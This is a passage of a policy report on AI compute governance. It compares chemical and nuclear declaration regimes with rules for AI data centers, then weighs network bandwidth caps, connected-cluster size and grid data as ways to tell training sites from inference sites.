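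Under one small exception, a laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it. The exemption depends on purpose, but the quantity is so low that a false claim could do only limited harm. The equivalent for AI would be to exempt inference sites too small to complete a worrying training run in any reasonable time.

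The convention also has something close to a change-of-use notice. Governments declare what their plants expect to do with the scheduled chemicals in the coming year, and must report any additional activity at least five days before it begins. For the higher-risk industrial chemicals, a plant must still be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years. Similarly, under the Commerce proposal, a company that no longer met the conditions would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. Either approach would help keep track of an AI site that stopped training but could easily start again.

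The comparison fails in one important respect, because a chemical's risk depends heavily on which chemical it is, while an H100 is the same chip at a training site as at an inference site. The convention can therefore set a threshold of one tonne for thiodiglycol and none for table salt, but a schedule of chips could not distinguish the two kinds of site. The chemical thresholds also apply to amounts that a plant has made or used, or expects to, which an inspector can check by comparing purchases, products and waste. The closest equivalent in AI is a threshold for the computation in a training run. A threshold for planned facilities has to rely on capacity, because no computation has taken place there yet.

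### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear safeguards are a closer precedent because they apply to facilities from the design stage. The IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a state to give each facility's "general character, purpose, nominal capacity and geographic location". The stated purpose helps the agency plan its inspections, but safeguards apply whether a reactor makes medical isotopes or generates electricity. The state must also report relevant modifications early enough for the agency to adjust its procedures, which in effect requires notice of a change of use, though not a fixed number of days in advance.

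The exemptions mostly concern very small amounts, such as a few grams of nuclear material in a measuring instrument. A larger exemption, which does depend on purpose, lets a state take material out of safeguards to fuel a military submarine, because the agreement forbids nuclear explosives rather than all military uses. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency, and safeguards must resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Critics have long regarded this as a loophole, since inspectors can no longer monitor material that could go into a weapon. An inference site below a higher threshold would be in a similar position, except that its operator would not have to arrange anything with the authority beforehand.

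Uranium enrichment is probably the best parallel. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, much as the same chips can serve a model or train one. The IAEA still inspects an enrichment plant whose operator declares that it will make only reactor fuel, and inspectors measure the uranium to check that declaration.

The agency also bases its detection goals on an estimate of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, conversion takes days or weeks, and the goal is to detect a diversion within a month. For low-enriched uranium, conversion would take roughly three months to a year, and the goal is detection within a year. An AI authority could likewise sort sites by how soon each could complete a prohibited run, and check the fastest ones most often.

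An AI inspectorate checking declared use would have less evidence than the IAEA does, because a training run leaves no missing material for inspectors to find. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore treats sites differently only after they are registered. It lets the technical body vary its checks by site and suggests closer monitoring of large data centers that have trained frontier models. A site's history is easier to verify than its operator's plans, although a new site has no history.

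## Network bandwidth as a marker of training capacity

Training usually sends far more data between pods than inference does, so bandwidth is a promising sign of whether a site could be used for training. An operator can change a site's declared use overnight, but changing the network between its chips takes equipment and labor. The network also appears in building plans and purchase orders, so an official can learn about it before the site opens. But the bandwidth thresholds in existing rules are much too high to distinguish training from inference, and enforcing a low enough threshold would require special equipment.

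### How much data each workload moves

During training, each copy of DeepSeek-R1 exchanges its gradient with the others at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume two bytes for each of the 671 billion parameters and a step of 10 seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude:

- Gradient: 671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB
- Sent by each copy: 1.34 TB ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 134 GB/s
- Sent and received together: about 268 GB/s

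In inference, only the text going in and out has to cross the boundary of a copy. For a node of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second, near the top of what current hardware achieves with this model, two bytes per token gives:

- 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

Training therefore moves roughly 100,000 times as much data. This ratio is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the step time or the number of tokens were off by a factor of ten.

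Scher and Thiergart found an even larger ratio in 2024 for Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Each copy used 128 H100s in training and took 6.2 seconds per step, so it had to send and receive gradients at about 131 GB/s each way. They estimated that the same chips would take in 85 KB/s of text when serving the model, about 1.5 million times less. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from faster inference in the newer estimate, which used 10,000 tokens per second per chip. The 2024 estimate used measurements of about 310.

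Developers can also divide a model by layers, with the first few layers on one pod and the next few on another. The pods then exchange intermediate results for each token instead of gradients for each parameter. In Llama 3.1, a token's intermediate result is a list of 16,384 numbers, each 16 bits long, and training sends a list of that size in each direction. Inference needs to send only the token itself, which takes 17 bits. By this count, training moves about 30,000 times as much data as inference for the same number of tokens, a smaller ratio than with gradients.

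### Triggers and caps

A rule can use bandwidth as a trigger or as a cap. A trigger is a level of installed bandwidth above which a cluster falls under the rule. A cap is a physical limit on traffic between pods, which an operator accepts in return for lighter treatment. The American texts and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues set triggers of 25 to 300 Gbit/s, while researchers have proposed caps of 1 Gbit/s or much less. The highest proposed cap comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design by Lucid Computing, which develops ways to verify how AI chips are used.

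The table shows how long a pod would need to send one 1.34 TB gradient at each bandwidth, if that bandwidth applied to the pod's whole connection. For comparison, the training step takes about 10 seconds.

| Source | Type | Gbit/s | Time to send the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Cap | 0.001 | 124 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Alert level, also suggested as a cap | 0.008 | 16 days |
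| Lucid Computing | Cap | 1 | 3 hours |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Trigger | 25 | 7 minutes |
| Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 | Trigger | 100 | 107 seconds |
| Proposed Commerce rule | Trigger | 300 | 36 seconds |

On this reading, even the 100 Gbit/s trigger would cover only networks reasonably good for training, because a conventional run on a slower network would take more than ten times as long as it should. But the American texts don't specify what the figure applies to. If it applies to each chip's link, a pod of 72 chips could have just under 7,200 Gbit/s in total without reaching the trigger, and could send the gradient in about 1.5 seconds.

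The triggers are also low for current equipment. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes the industry's move from 400 to 800 Gbit/s and now toward 1,600, with bandwidth doubling about every two years. One current link can therefore exceed all three triggers. Triggers this low help separate AI clusters from office networks and hobbyists' machines, but they cover a modern inference site as readily as a training site if both use standard equipment.

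A site below a trigger also doesn't belong in the same category as one under a cap. A 20 Gbit/s network falls below the treaty's bandwidth trigger but can carry 2,500 times as much data as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap would allow. An operator with such a network has shown that it lacks the best equipment for training, which is much weaker evidence than showing that its pods can exchange little more than text.

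### The networks that inference sites install

An inference site can do without much of the equipment that training needs. In a guide to a Lenovo server system, Cisco describes the adapters that link AI chips in different servers as optional for pure inference, but recommends at least 200 Gbit/s per chip for training and fine-tuning. That is below the 300 Gbit/s trigger if the trigger applies to each link. If it applies to each server, a server with four chips, like those in Cisco's test, would exceed it with a total of at least 800 Gbit/s.

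However, the largest models often need fast links between servers even when they only answer questions. According to DeepSeek's published account, its inference system spreads one copy of the model over 18 servers, or 144 chips, to generate text. This method, wide expert parallelism, places different parts of the model on different chips and sends each token to the parts it needs. It is now common enough that *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) includes it in a benchmark of inference hardware. The benchmark also covers disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips processes the customer's prompt and another generates the answer. The first group must send its intermediate results to the second, which takes much more bandwidth than sending the text.

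Companies that sell networks are planning for more of this traffic. In *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*, a talk from the optical-link company Lightmatter, Madhavan (2026) argues that long prompts force operators to split models over many chips, first for computation and then for memory. According to GamesBeat's *Delos AI improves inference with 1,000X higher scale*, Delos Data has designed an inference cluster whose fast links would connect thousands of chips. Both companies have an interest in saying that the network limits inference, but DeepSeek's system shows that at least some operators already need such links.

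An official who sees a fast network in a facility's plans cannot conclude much about whether the facility will be used for training. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that AI data centers often have one network for customers' requests and another for traffic between AI chips. The second network carries gradients during training and the traffic of models split across servers during inference. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data center industry, found that operators typically used the same clusters for both training and inference.

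The absence of a fast network between pods is more informative than its presence, and newer hardware makes it more practical to run inference without one. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.5 TB of fast memory. Lucid Computing calculates that a 6-trillion-parameter model would take up 6 TB in 8-bit arithmetic, so a copy fits in one rack and needs no fast link to the next. An operator can build an efficient inference site this way, but doing so gives up the option of using the racks together for training later. Many operators will want to keep that option, which is a reason to expect fast networks at inference sites even where nobody currently needs them.

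### The bandwidth limit in US chip exports

The United States has already tried to control AI hardware by its bandwidth. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of chips to China only if they both exceeded a certain computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips that were about as fast at AI calculations but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. Nvidia could legally sell both in China, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

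In October 2023, the department revised the rule to remove the bandwidth condition, keep a limit on computing speed and add one on performance density, which is speed relative to chip area. It presented the revision as a way to close loopholes, and the new rule covered the A800 and H800. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the export controls still cannot stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips to get the same computing power.

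The proposed Commerce rule on clusters had the same weakness as the 2022 export rule, because it exempted any operator that stayed under the bandwidth threshold, no matter how many chips it had.

The H800 precedent is weaker evidence against caps. Nvidia cut the H800's bandwidth by a little more than half compared with the H100, on links that mostly connect chips within a server. A chip can still train well with the remaining bandwidth. The caps in the table would not limit the links inside each pod, but they would cut traffic between pods to a small fraction of what conventional training uses.

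### How a capped pod would work

The idea of capped pods started with chip manufacturing. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed that manufacturers could sell AI chips in a "fixed set", a small group with fast links to one another that would be hard to connect to other chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted this to chips already in use by putting the restriction in the network equipment. That makes it possible to retrofit an existing data center, but inspectors need access to the building.

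In their version, each pod connects to the rest of the site through a switch with two settings. The slow setting carries about 1 Mbit/s, enough for text, and the fast one carries about 400 Gbit/s. An inspector can see which setting is on, in person or by security camera, without learning anything about the model, its data or its users. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the switch is the pod's only connection, which includes checking for undeclared wireless equipment.

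To choose the slow setting, Scher and Thiergart started from the 131 GB/s that Llama 3.1 needed and assumed that better training methods could reduce this 10,000-fold:

- Reduced training traffic: 131 GB/s ÷ 10,000 = 13.1 MB/s
- Text traffic during inference: 0.085 MB/s
- Proposed cap: 1 Mbit/s = 0.125 MB/s

The cap is somewhat above the inference traffic and about 100 times lower than the reduced training traffic. A training run would therefore take about 100 times longer than with an unrestricted network, even with the better methods. This delay is intended to be long enough to deter a state. The number is illustrative, since little public data was available on large inference clusters.

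A pod with the switch always on the slow setting would be useless, because loading Llama 3.1 into its memory would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, and setting separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. They estimate output at only 17 KB/s, a fifth of the input, because models generate text more slowly than they process it. A tighter limit on output would hamper training, which needs bandwidth in both directions, without affecting customers.

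Some companies, including Anthropic, already restrict outgoing traffic to protect their models from theft. A large model's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a limit on uploads can make them slow to steal. These limits apply to much larger groups of machines than a pod. If sending one set of parameters takes ten hours, that is a serious obstacle to exchanging gradients at every training step but little protection against a thief who needs only one copy.

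Scher and Thiergart thought the equipment could be ready in less than two years, and by 2026 several groups were working on it. The engineering company Amodo built a prototype that uses processors that manage network traffic to limit the bandwidth of individual trays, the removable units of a server rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the prototype a success that supports the feasibility of caps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on the same idea in a design that monitors the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world, but the design has not reached the prototype stage. Lucid Computing is still working on its first implementation.

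### The 2026 experiment

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether traffic between servers distinguishes training from inference. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100), joined by a single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A program on each server recorded the data that crossed the link, and the system raised an alert if the rate exceeded 1 MB/s or the total exceeded 2 GB in an hour.

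| Workload | Model | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and a small Mixtral model (3.7 billion) | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | None most of the time, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Answering questions in text | Llama 2 (70 billion) | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
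| Generating five-second videos | Wan 2.2 | Under 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Conventional training exceeded the alert level by a factor of at least 2,000, while text inference stayed about 100 times below it. Video was less of a problem than images because, although video files are larger, they take so much computation to produce that the chips send data less often.

The low-communication run was an attempt to get under the limit. Each server trained on its own and exchanged updates with the other only once every 500 steps. This reduced total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange was still large enough to trigger the alert.

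Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic without slowing the link, so their result is stronger evidence for an alarm than for a cap. They state that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would prevent a prohibited run from finishing in a reasonable time. Their totals support this for the conventional run, whose 10 TB would take about 116 days to send at that rate, but the low-communication run's 100 GB would take only about 28 hours. The model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one would have larger updates to send, but the experiment doesn't establish how much a cap would slow a serious attempt.

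The alarm was also easy to defeat. It ran as ordinary software on the servers it monitored, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its reports. It took a reading only every 15 seconds and covered only the connections they expected the workloads to use. They recommend it for building confidence within one country and say it is not ready for enforcement.

Loading a model raised false alarms because every inference run began by copying the model onto the chips at more than 1 MB/s. An authority could make an exception for occasional bursts, or have inspectors check the model on a trusted server before it enters the pod. Unlike training, model loading sends data in only one direction, so a better monitor might distinguish the two.

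The tests used only four older chips, while one copy of a model at a commercial site may occupy dozens. The test models were small enough to fit on one or two chips, and the links between chips inside each server were about 20 times slower than is normal in a training cluster. The conventional runs also divided the model's parameters between the two servers and sent them across the link along with the gradients, which produced somewhat more traffic than the simplest form of training would.

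Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of parameters), both of which may need much less bandwidth than the runs in the table. They also left out the short experiments that take up much of developers' computing power, as well as other uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about pre-training and ordinary serving, but little evidence about the kinds of training that most resemble inference.

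### Room for images and larger pods

A bandwidth cap has to be high enough for every legitimate service at the site, and setting one is harder than the experiment suggests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy node of 72 chips exchanges 1.4 MB/s of text, so a cap of 1 MB/s would slow it down. If a node of that size generated images at the same rate per chip as their two-chip servers, its traffic could peak at about 25 MB/s.

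Lucid Computing set its bandwidth cap to allow for the busiest inference it could foresee on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. It estimates that incoming text would take up to 5 or 6 MB/s, including encryption and formatting overhead, and that a service handling many images might receive 30 to 60 MB/s. The cap is 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s), about twice the top of that range. The company used an AI model to produce these estimates and has not yet tested them on real equipment.

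Part of the difference between the proposed caps comes from the size of the pods. Dividing each cap by the number of chips gives:

- Scher and Thiergart: 1 Mbit/s ÷ 128 chips ≈ 0.008 Mbit/s per chip
- Sarbakysh and Moskvin: 8 Mbit/s ÷ 2 chips = 4 Mbit/s per chip
- Lucid Computing: 1,000 Mbit/s ÷ 72 chips ≈ 14 Mbit/s per chip

The two 2026 proposals allow fairly similar traffic per chip, and both allow hundreds of times more than the 2024 proposal. A rule that capped bandwidth in Gbit/s without specifying pod size could be strict for one site and lax for another.

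A looser cap provides less protection. Lucid Computing estimates that its design would make training at least 350 times more expensive, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times, but only for a model ten times larger than the ones its pods can serve. Such a model would not fit in one pod, so the pods would have to exchange data constantly. The design's router makes this exchange harder by sending each request to a random pod. The company doesn't claim to prevent the training of models that fit in a single pod.

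The restrictions would also affect how developers serve their models. Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod could only receive requests and return outputs. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, software outside the pod would have to do it and send the result back as a new request. The company expects only modest changes for ordinary text services but considerable disruption for research and fine-tuning. An operator might accept this at a site that only serves customers, but it would be much less attractive at a site that also runs experiments.

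Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most pods to text under a tight bandwidth cap, and giving the few that handle images or video more bandwidth and closer oversight. This would work less well if most services came to use images. AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, for example, can take in a steady stream of images.

### Low-communication training

Low-communication training methods reduce the data that pods exchange. Each pod trains separately for longer between updates, and some methods also compress the updates. Researchers developed these methods mainly to train models on chips in different places, where fast links are expensive or unavailable. The 2026 experiment used DiLoCo, a method from 2023.

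The early evidence came from small models. Scher and Thiergart cite a test in which a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well as it did with conventional training, and a later test in which a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse. By 2026, developers had used a related method to train the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B. That run involved only about 20 groups of chips, whereas a capped frontier data center would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of pods. Nobody has published a careful comparison with conventional training at that scale, so it is uncertain how much quality would be lost or how much extra computation would be needed.

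These methods undermine triggers the most. A trigger of 25 to 300 Gbit/s excludes slower networks because they are assumed to be poorly suited to large-scale training, but that assumption becomes less reliable as training needs less bandwidth. If the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart assume were possible for DeepSeek-R1, each copy would need about 0.1 Gbit/s, far below all of the triggers.

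Bandwidth caps have a larger margin, but it is shrinking as training needs less bandwidth and inference uses more. In the 2024 estimate for Llama 3.1, the reduced training traffic of 13.1 MB/s was still about 150 times the traffic of text inference. With the same reduction, the 2026 figures for DeepSeek-R1 are 13.4 MB/s for training and 1.4 MB/s for inference, a ratio of about ten. Lucid Computing estimates that image-heavy inference uses 30 to 60 MB/s, which would be more than the training run.

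This comparison is rough. The 10,000-fold reduction combines results from small models and from fine-tuning, and may be unattainable for a frontier model. Faster chips also complete training steps sooner, which would raise the training traffic again. Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that better methods will ever close the gap between gradients and text, though they expect that the limits will have to change over time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, however, warn that further advances might allow training below the limits. Writing any of these figures into a statute, where it might stay for a decade, would be a considerable risk.

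Reinforcement learning could make bandwidth a weaker marker of training capacity even if low-communication methods don't improve. Pods that only generate attempts at tasks have the same network needs as pods that serve customers, so a cap on traffic between pods would barely slow them. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about models that generate training data for other models. If such work came to make up most of the computation behind a new model, the cap would restrain only a small part of that computation.

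### What a cap could change in a notification rule

To verify a cap, inspectors have to examine the switches, trace the cables and install cameras. They can do this only at a site they know about, so a cap is a poor reason to exempt an operator from notifying the authority. It is a better reason to lighten the operator's duties after the notice. An operator could describe its capped pods in the notice and, once inspectors had checked them, face fewer questions and visits than an operator with an uncapped network.

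A bandwidth cap would give the authority more time to respond. If it made training 100 times slower, a 10^26 FLOP run that a site with 100,000 H100s could otherwise complete in 29 days would take about eight years. The operator could remove the cap, which is ordinary network equipment, but cameras would reveal the removal, and the authority would still have at least the length of the uncapped run to respond. Scher and Thiergart regard this reversibility as a strength as well as a weakness, because a government may be more willing to accept limits that it can undo.

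A plan that simply leaves out the fast network, with no inspection afterward, is worth much less. With 92 days to discover a conversion and 30 to respond, the safe limit for an unreported inference site was about 24,000 H100s. If the operator needed 30 days to install the missing network, the limit would rise only to about 32,000:

- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.40 × (92 + 30 − 30) days) ≈ 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 32,000 H100s

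The lack of a high-bandwidth network could therefore justify a somewhat higher threshold, but the increase should be far less than the tenfold difference between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that coarse measures are enough for a treaty between rivals. Knowing what fraction of a site's computing power goes to training, for instance, would not reveal whether the operator was running a prohibited model. Cankaya proposes that inspectors collect evidence identifying every workload. This is a strong objection to using caps to enforce detailed rules about models, but it matters less for a notification rule, which only has to determine which sites deserve more attention.

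A bandwidth cap also doesn't restrict training inside a pod, so it must be combined with a limit on pod size. A pod of 128 H100s, the size that Scher and Thiergart chose, would need more than six years to complete 10^25 FLOP at 40% of its rated speed. One of Google's TPU 8i pods, with the computing power of about 2,600 H100s, could do it in less than four months without sending any gradients outside the pod. Even the smaller pod could complete 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on further training of existing models, in about 23 days.

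## Size of the connected cluster as a marker of training capacity

Bandwidth caps work only if the pods behind them are small, so a rule might measure pod size directly. A large training run needs thousands of chips working as one machine, whereas one copy of a model runs on dozens of chips or a few hundred. The largest group of chips on a single fast network could be a better indicator of a site's training capacity than its total number of chips. The gap in chips needed for training and inference is wide for training runs of 10^26 FLOP but disappears for much smaller ones. A campus that serves customers may also have all its chips on one network, as Microsoft's newest campuses do.

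### Three ways to count a site's chips

A rule could use any of these measures:

- Total chips: every AI chip on the site.
- Largest connected block: the most chips that share one network fast enough for conventional training. A block can contain many pods.
- Largest usable set: the most chips the operator could put to work on one training run.

The usable set is smaller than the block if tenants control some of the chips or if the chips don't work well together, as was reportedly the case with the mixed hardware at Colossus 1. The set can be larger than the block if the operator uses low-communication training or links the site to others.

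Suppose two sites each have 50,000 H100s. One connects them all, and the other divides them into 694 pods of 72, with 32 chips left over. The times below assume that training runs at 40% of the chips' rated speed.

| Measure | One block | 72-chip pods |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Largest connected block | 50,000 | 72 |
| Largest usable set, conventional training | 50,000 | 72 |
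| Largest usable set, low-communication training | 50,000 | Up to 49,968 |
| Time for 10^26 FLOP, conventional training | 59 days | 111 years |
| Time for 10^23 FLOP, conventional training | 84 minutes | 41 days |

The two sites count the same under a threshold based on total chips, but differ by a factor of almost 700 under one based on the size of connected blocks. How much their training capacity actually differs depends on how well low-communication training works, and nobody has shown that it works well across 694 groups of chips.

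### How large a block a training run needs

The block needed for a run depends on the computation and the time available. If an operator is willing to wait 180 days, at 40% of rated speed, the minimum is:

- 10^26 FLOP: about 16,300 H100s
- 10^25 FLOP: about 1,630 H100s
- 10^24 FLOP: about 163 H100s

A 10^26 FLOP training run needs a connected block about a hundred times larger than the 144 chips that DeepSeek's inference system uses for one copy of its model. At 10^25 FLOP the gap is less reliable, because one of Google's TPU 8i inference pods, equal to about 2,600 H100s, would be large enough for the run. At 10^24 FLOP the marker fails completely, because a single rack of 72 GB200s, equal to about 182 H100s, would be enough.

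The gap will also narrow over time. If the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that now takes 16,300 H100s to train would take about 5,400 after one year and 1,800 after two. At that point, one of Google's current inference pods could train it.

Operators could also stay below a per-block threshold by building smaller blocks. With a limit of 10,000 chips, the owner of 50,000 could build six blocks of about 8,300. Each block could complete 10^25 FLOP in 35 days, and the owner could connect them later by adding switches and cables. Adding a missing network to any other site takes the same work, so small blocks justify only the same modest increase in the threshold.

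Reinforcement learning also weakens this measure. If generating attempts takes 73% of the chip time, as in the earlier illustration, a developer using 50,000 chips would need only about 13,600 of them in a connected block.

### How real campuses are connected

The best public data on large AI sites covers only total chips. Epoch AI lists 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of computing equipment. It counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 km apart, but says they "may or may not be networked together". Its figure of 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 is therefore not necessarily the size of one connected cluster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also says that a data center may run many workloads at once or divide its chips among several users.

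According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each Fairwater campus runs "a single, coherent cluster" of Nvidia chips. Each rack holds up to 72 chips, and a network connects the racks at 800 Gbit/s per chip. The design can connect hundreds of thousands of chips on one network. Epoch AI counts 769,000 H100-equivalents at the Atlanta campus, which would be roughly 300,000 chips if all of them are GB200s.

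Fairwater is also meant for inference. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the sites as built for "training and running new AI models", with OpenAI and Microsoft's Copilot assistant among the users. If Microsoft used the Atlanta campus only for inference, its largest connected block would be just as big. A threshold based on block size would then still correctly identify the campus as capable of training, but would not exempt it as an inference site.

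More inference sites may have networks built for training as companies replace their training clusters and use the old ones for inference. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, which held that record in September 2024, now serves Anthropic's customers.

Some clusters of AI chips lack the connections needed for the most demanding AI work, according to an older dataset from Epoch AI, but many clusters in that dataset have nothing to do with AI. The dataset also doesn't show how many large inference campuses use isolated pods. If few do, a higher threshold for small blocks would exempt hardly any of them.

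### Training across linked campuses

Counting the chips at one site also misses training runs that span several. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on chips in more than one data center. Microsoft now builds campuses for this purpose, because land and power are too scarce to put everything in one place. Its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a private fiber network connects them to each other and to older AI clusters. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training the newest models takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

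Distance is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Light takes about six milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fiber, while a training step can take ten seconds. The two campuses also don't need a separate long-distance link for every chip. Each can add up its own gradients first and send only the total:

average gradient = (total from Wisconsin + total from Atlanta) ÷ number of copies

For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each campus would send 1.34 TB per training step, however many chips it had. Two links of 800 Gbit/s could carry that in about seven seconds. The operator would want more bandwidth to avoid leaving chips idle, but this is far less than the bandwidth of the network inside each campus.

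Microsoft's announcements are better evidence of what it designed than of what it has done. They appeared in November 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site had no AI chips running in late January 2026. It had about 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April. Neither announcement names a model trained across both campuses, and Russinovich said nobody had yet faced the problem of training across regions because nobody had reached that scale. If the link did not reduce efficiency, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 38 days in Atlanta alone and 24 days with Wisconsin's chips added.

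This weakens any rule that counts only machines in a "single datacenter", as Executive Order 14110 did. The condition makes no difference to Fairwater Atlanta, which has more than seven times the H100-equivalents needed to reach the order's threshold, but it matters for smaller sites. Eight linked campuses with 15,000 H100s each would have 120,000 in total, enough to exceed the threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, but no single campus would have to report.

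A test of physical proximity can fail even within one campus. Under *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, a large load can include several facilities "at a single site behind one or more point(s) of interconnection", meaning connections to the grid. NERC's draft registration rule, as summarized in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), refers to a single point of interconnection and a load of at least 20 MW. A campus with two separate 15 MW connections would be one site under the guideline but might fall outside the draft rule.

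Dropping the location condition, as the proposed Commerce rule did, can make the definition of a cluster too broad. If Microsoft's long-distance links were fast enough to count, much of its AI fleet could become a single cluster, nearly as large as the company's total capacity. A narrower rule could require each site's notice to list its dedicated links to other AI sites, and combine chip counts only for sites that could share a training run.

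Because distributed training lets many data centers act as one, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward, and less on searching for hidden data centers. With a record of where the chips went, an authority could add up an operator's capacity without first deciding which data centers count as one cluster.

### Clues in plans and orders

Before a site opens, the order for network equipment is the best evidence of block size. If the single-block site in the example copied Fairwater's design, it would need 50,000 connections of 800 Gbit/s to link chips in different racks. The site with isolated pods could use one modest connection per pod, or 694 in total. The quantity of equipment is more informative than the type, because Microsoft uses standard Ethernet hardware that an inference site might also buy. An operator could still order the extra switches after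 filing its plans, so an official would need to see later orders too.

The building's layout can also suggest a large block of connected chips. Microsoft gave Fairwater two stories to place racks closer together and shorten the cables between them. A two-story plan made for this reason is fairly good evidence that the operator wants all the chips to work together, but a single-story plan is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since the operator may just be using longer cables.

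Power density mainly distinguishes AI sites from ordinary data centers. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, gives 10 to 15 kW per rack for traditional computing and 30 kW or more for AI. Fairwater's racks draw about 140 kW each. But a 72-chip rack needs similar power whether or not it has a fast connection to the next one, so density is little help in estimating the size of the connected cluster.

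Backup power is a less obvious clue. Training is easier to interrupt than inference, so a training site may need less of it. Meier and colleagues note that AI sites that save checkpoints may not need uninterruptible power supplies, the batteries that take over when the grid fails. Microsoft left these and on-site generators out of the power supply for its AI chips in Atlanta, where it says the grid is reliable enough. An inference operator could make the same choice if it could redirect customers to another site, so a lack of backup power should prompt further questions but doesn't prove that a site is used for training.

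Location is even weaker evidence. A remote site with cheap land and power suits training, but it can also generate text for users, because a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters when an answer takes seconds to produce.

### How grid operators describe AI loads

Power companies need to know how a site will use electricity before they connect it, so they already ask some of the questions that an AI authority would. In a survey, ERCOT (2025), which operates most of the Texas grid, asks for a site plan, the type of load, a schedule of growth and a typical daily load curve. It also asks how much and how quickly the site's power use will rise and fall because of a "machine learning computational process". Finally, it asks how much computing the site's operator could move to data centers outside ERCOT's territory if the site lost power. The answer could help identify linked campuses.

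NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on May 4, 2026, goes further. It tells grid planners to find out whether a facility will be used for AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or traditional computing, with percentages for mixed sites. It also advises them to review a site again if its owner repurposes it for "a significantly different application". NERC's example is a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training site. The alert doesn't mention a switch from inference to training, and grid companies face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

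The draft registration rule, however, would apply regardless of how a site uses its computing. A site would qualify if it had a load of at least 20 MW, at least 1 MW of computing, and a high-voltage connection. At 1.45 kW per chip, 20 MW would power about 13,800 H100s. NERC would set one threshold for every kind of computing and ask about use separately, as the chemical and nuclear regimes do.

Grid engineers ask what a data center is used for because they expect training and inference to draw power differently. Meier and colleagues rate training as highly variable and inference as moderately variable. Power rises during the forward and backward passes of training and falls between them. If one machine fails, the whole run can stop, cutting the active load by 30% to 50%, and this can happen tens of times a day. But they also report that inference load can drop by 80% to 90% in under a second,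 and NERC lists both training and inference as causes of rapid changes in demand in a separate explainer.

Both descriptions can be true, since swings that add up in training largely cancel out across independent inference pods. Suppose that each pod's power typically varies by 30% around its average, and that the 50,000-chip site draws 72.5 MW:

- All pods in step: 72.5 MW × 0.30 ≈ 22 MW
- 694 pods varying independently: 72.5 MW × 0.30 ÷ √694 ≈ 0.8 MW

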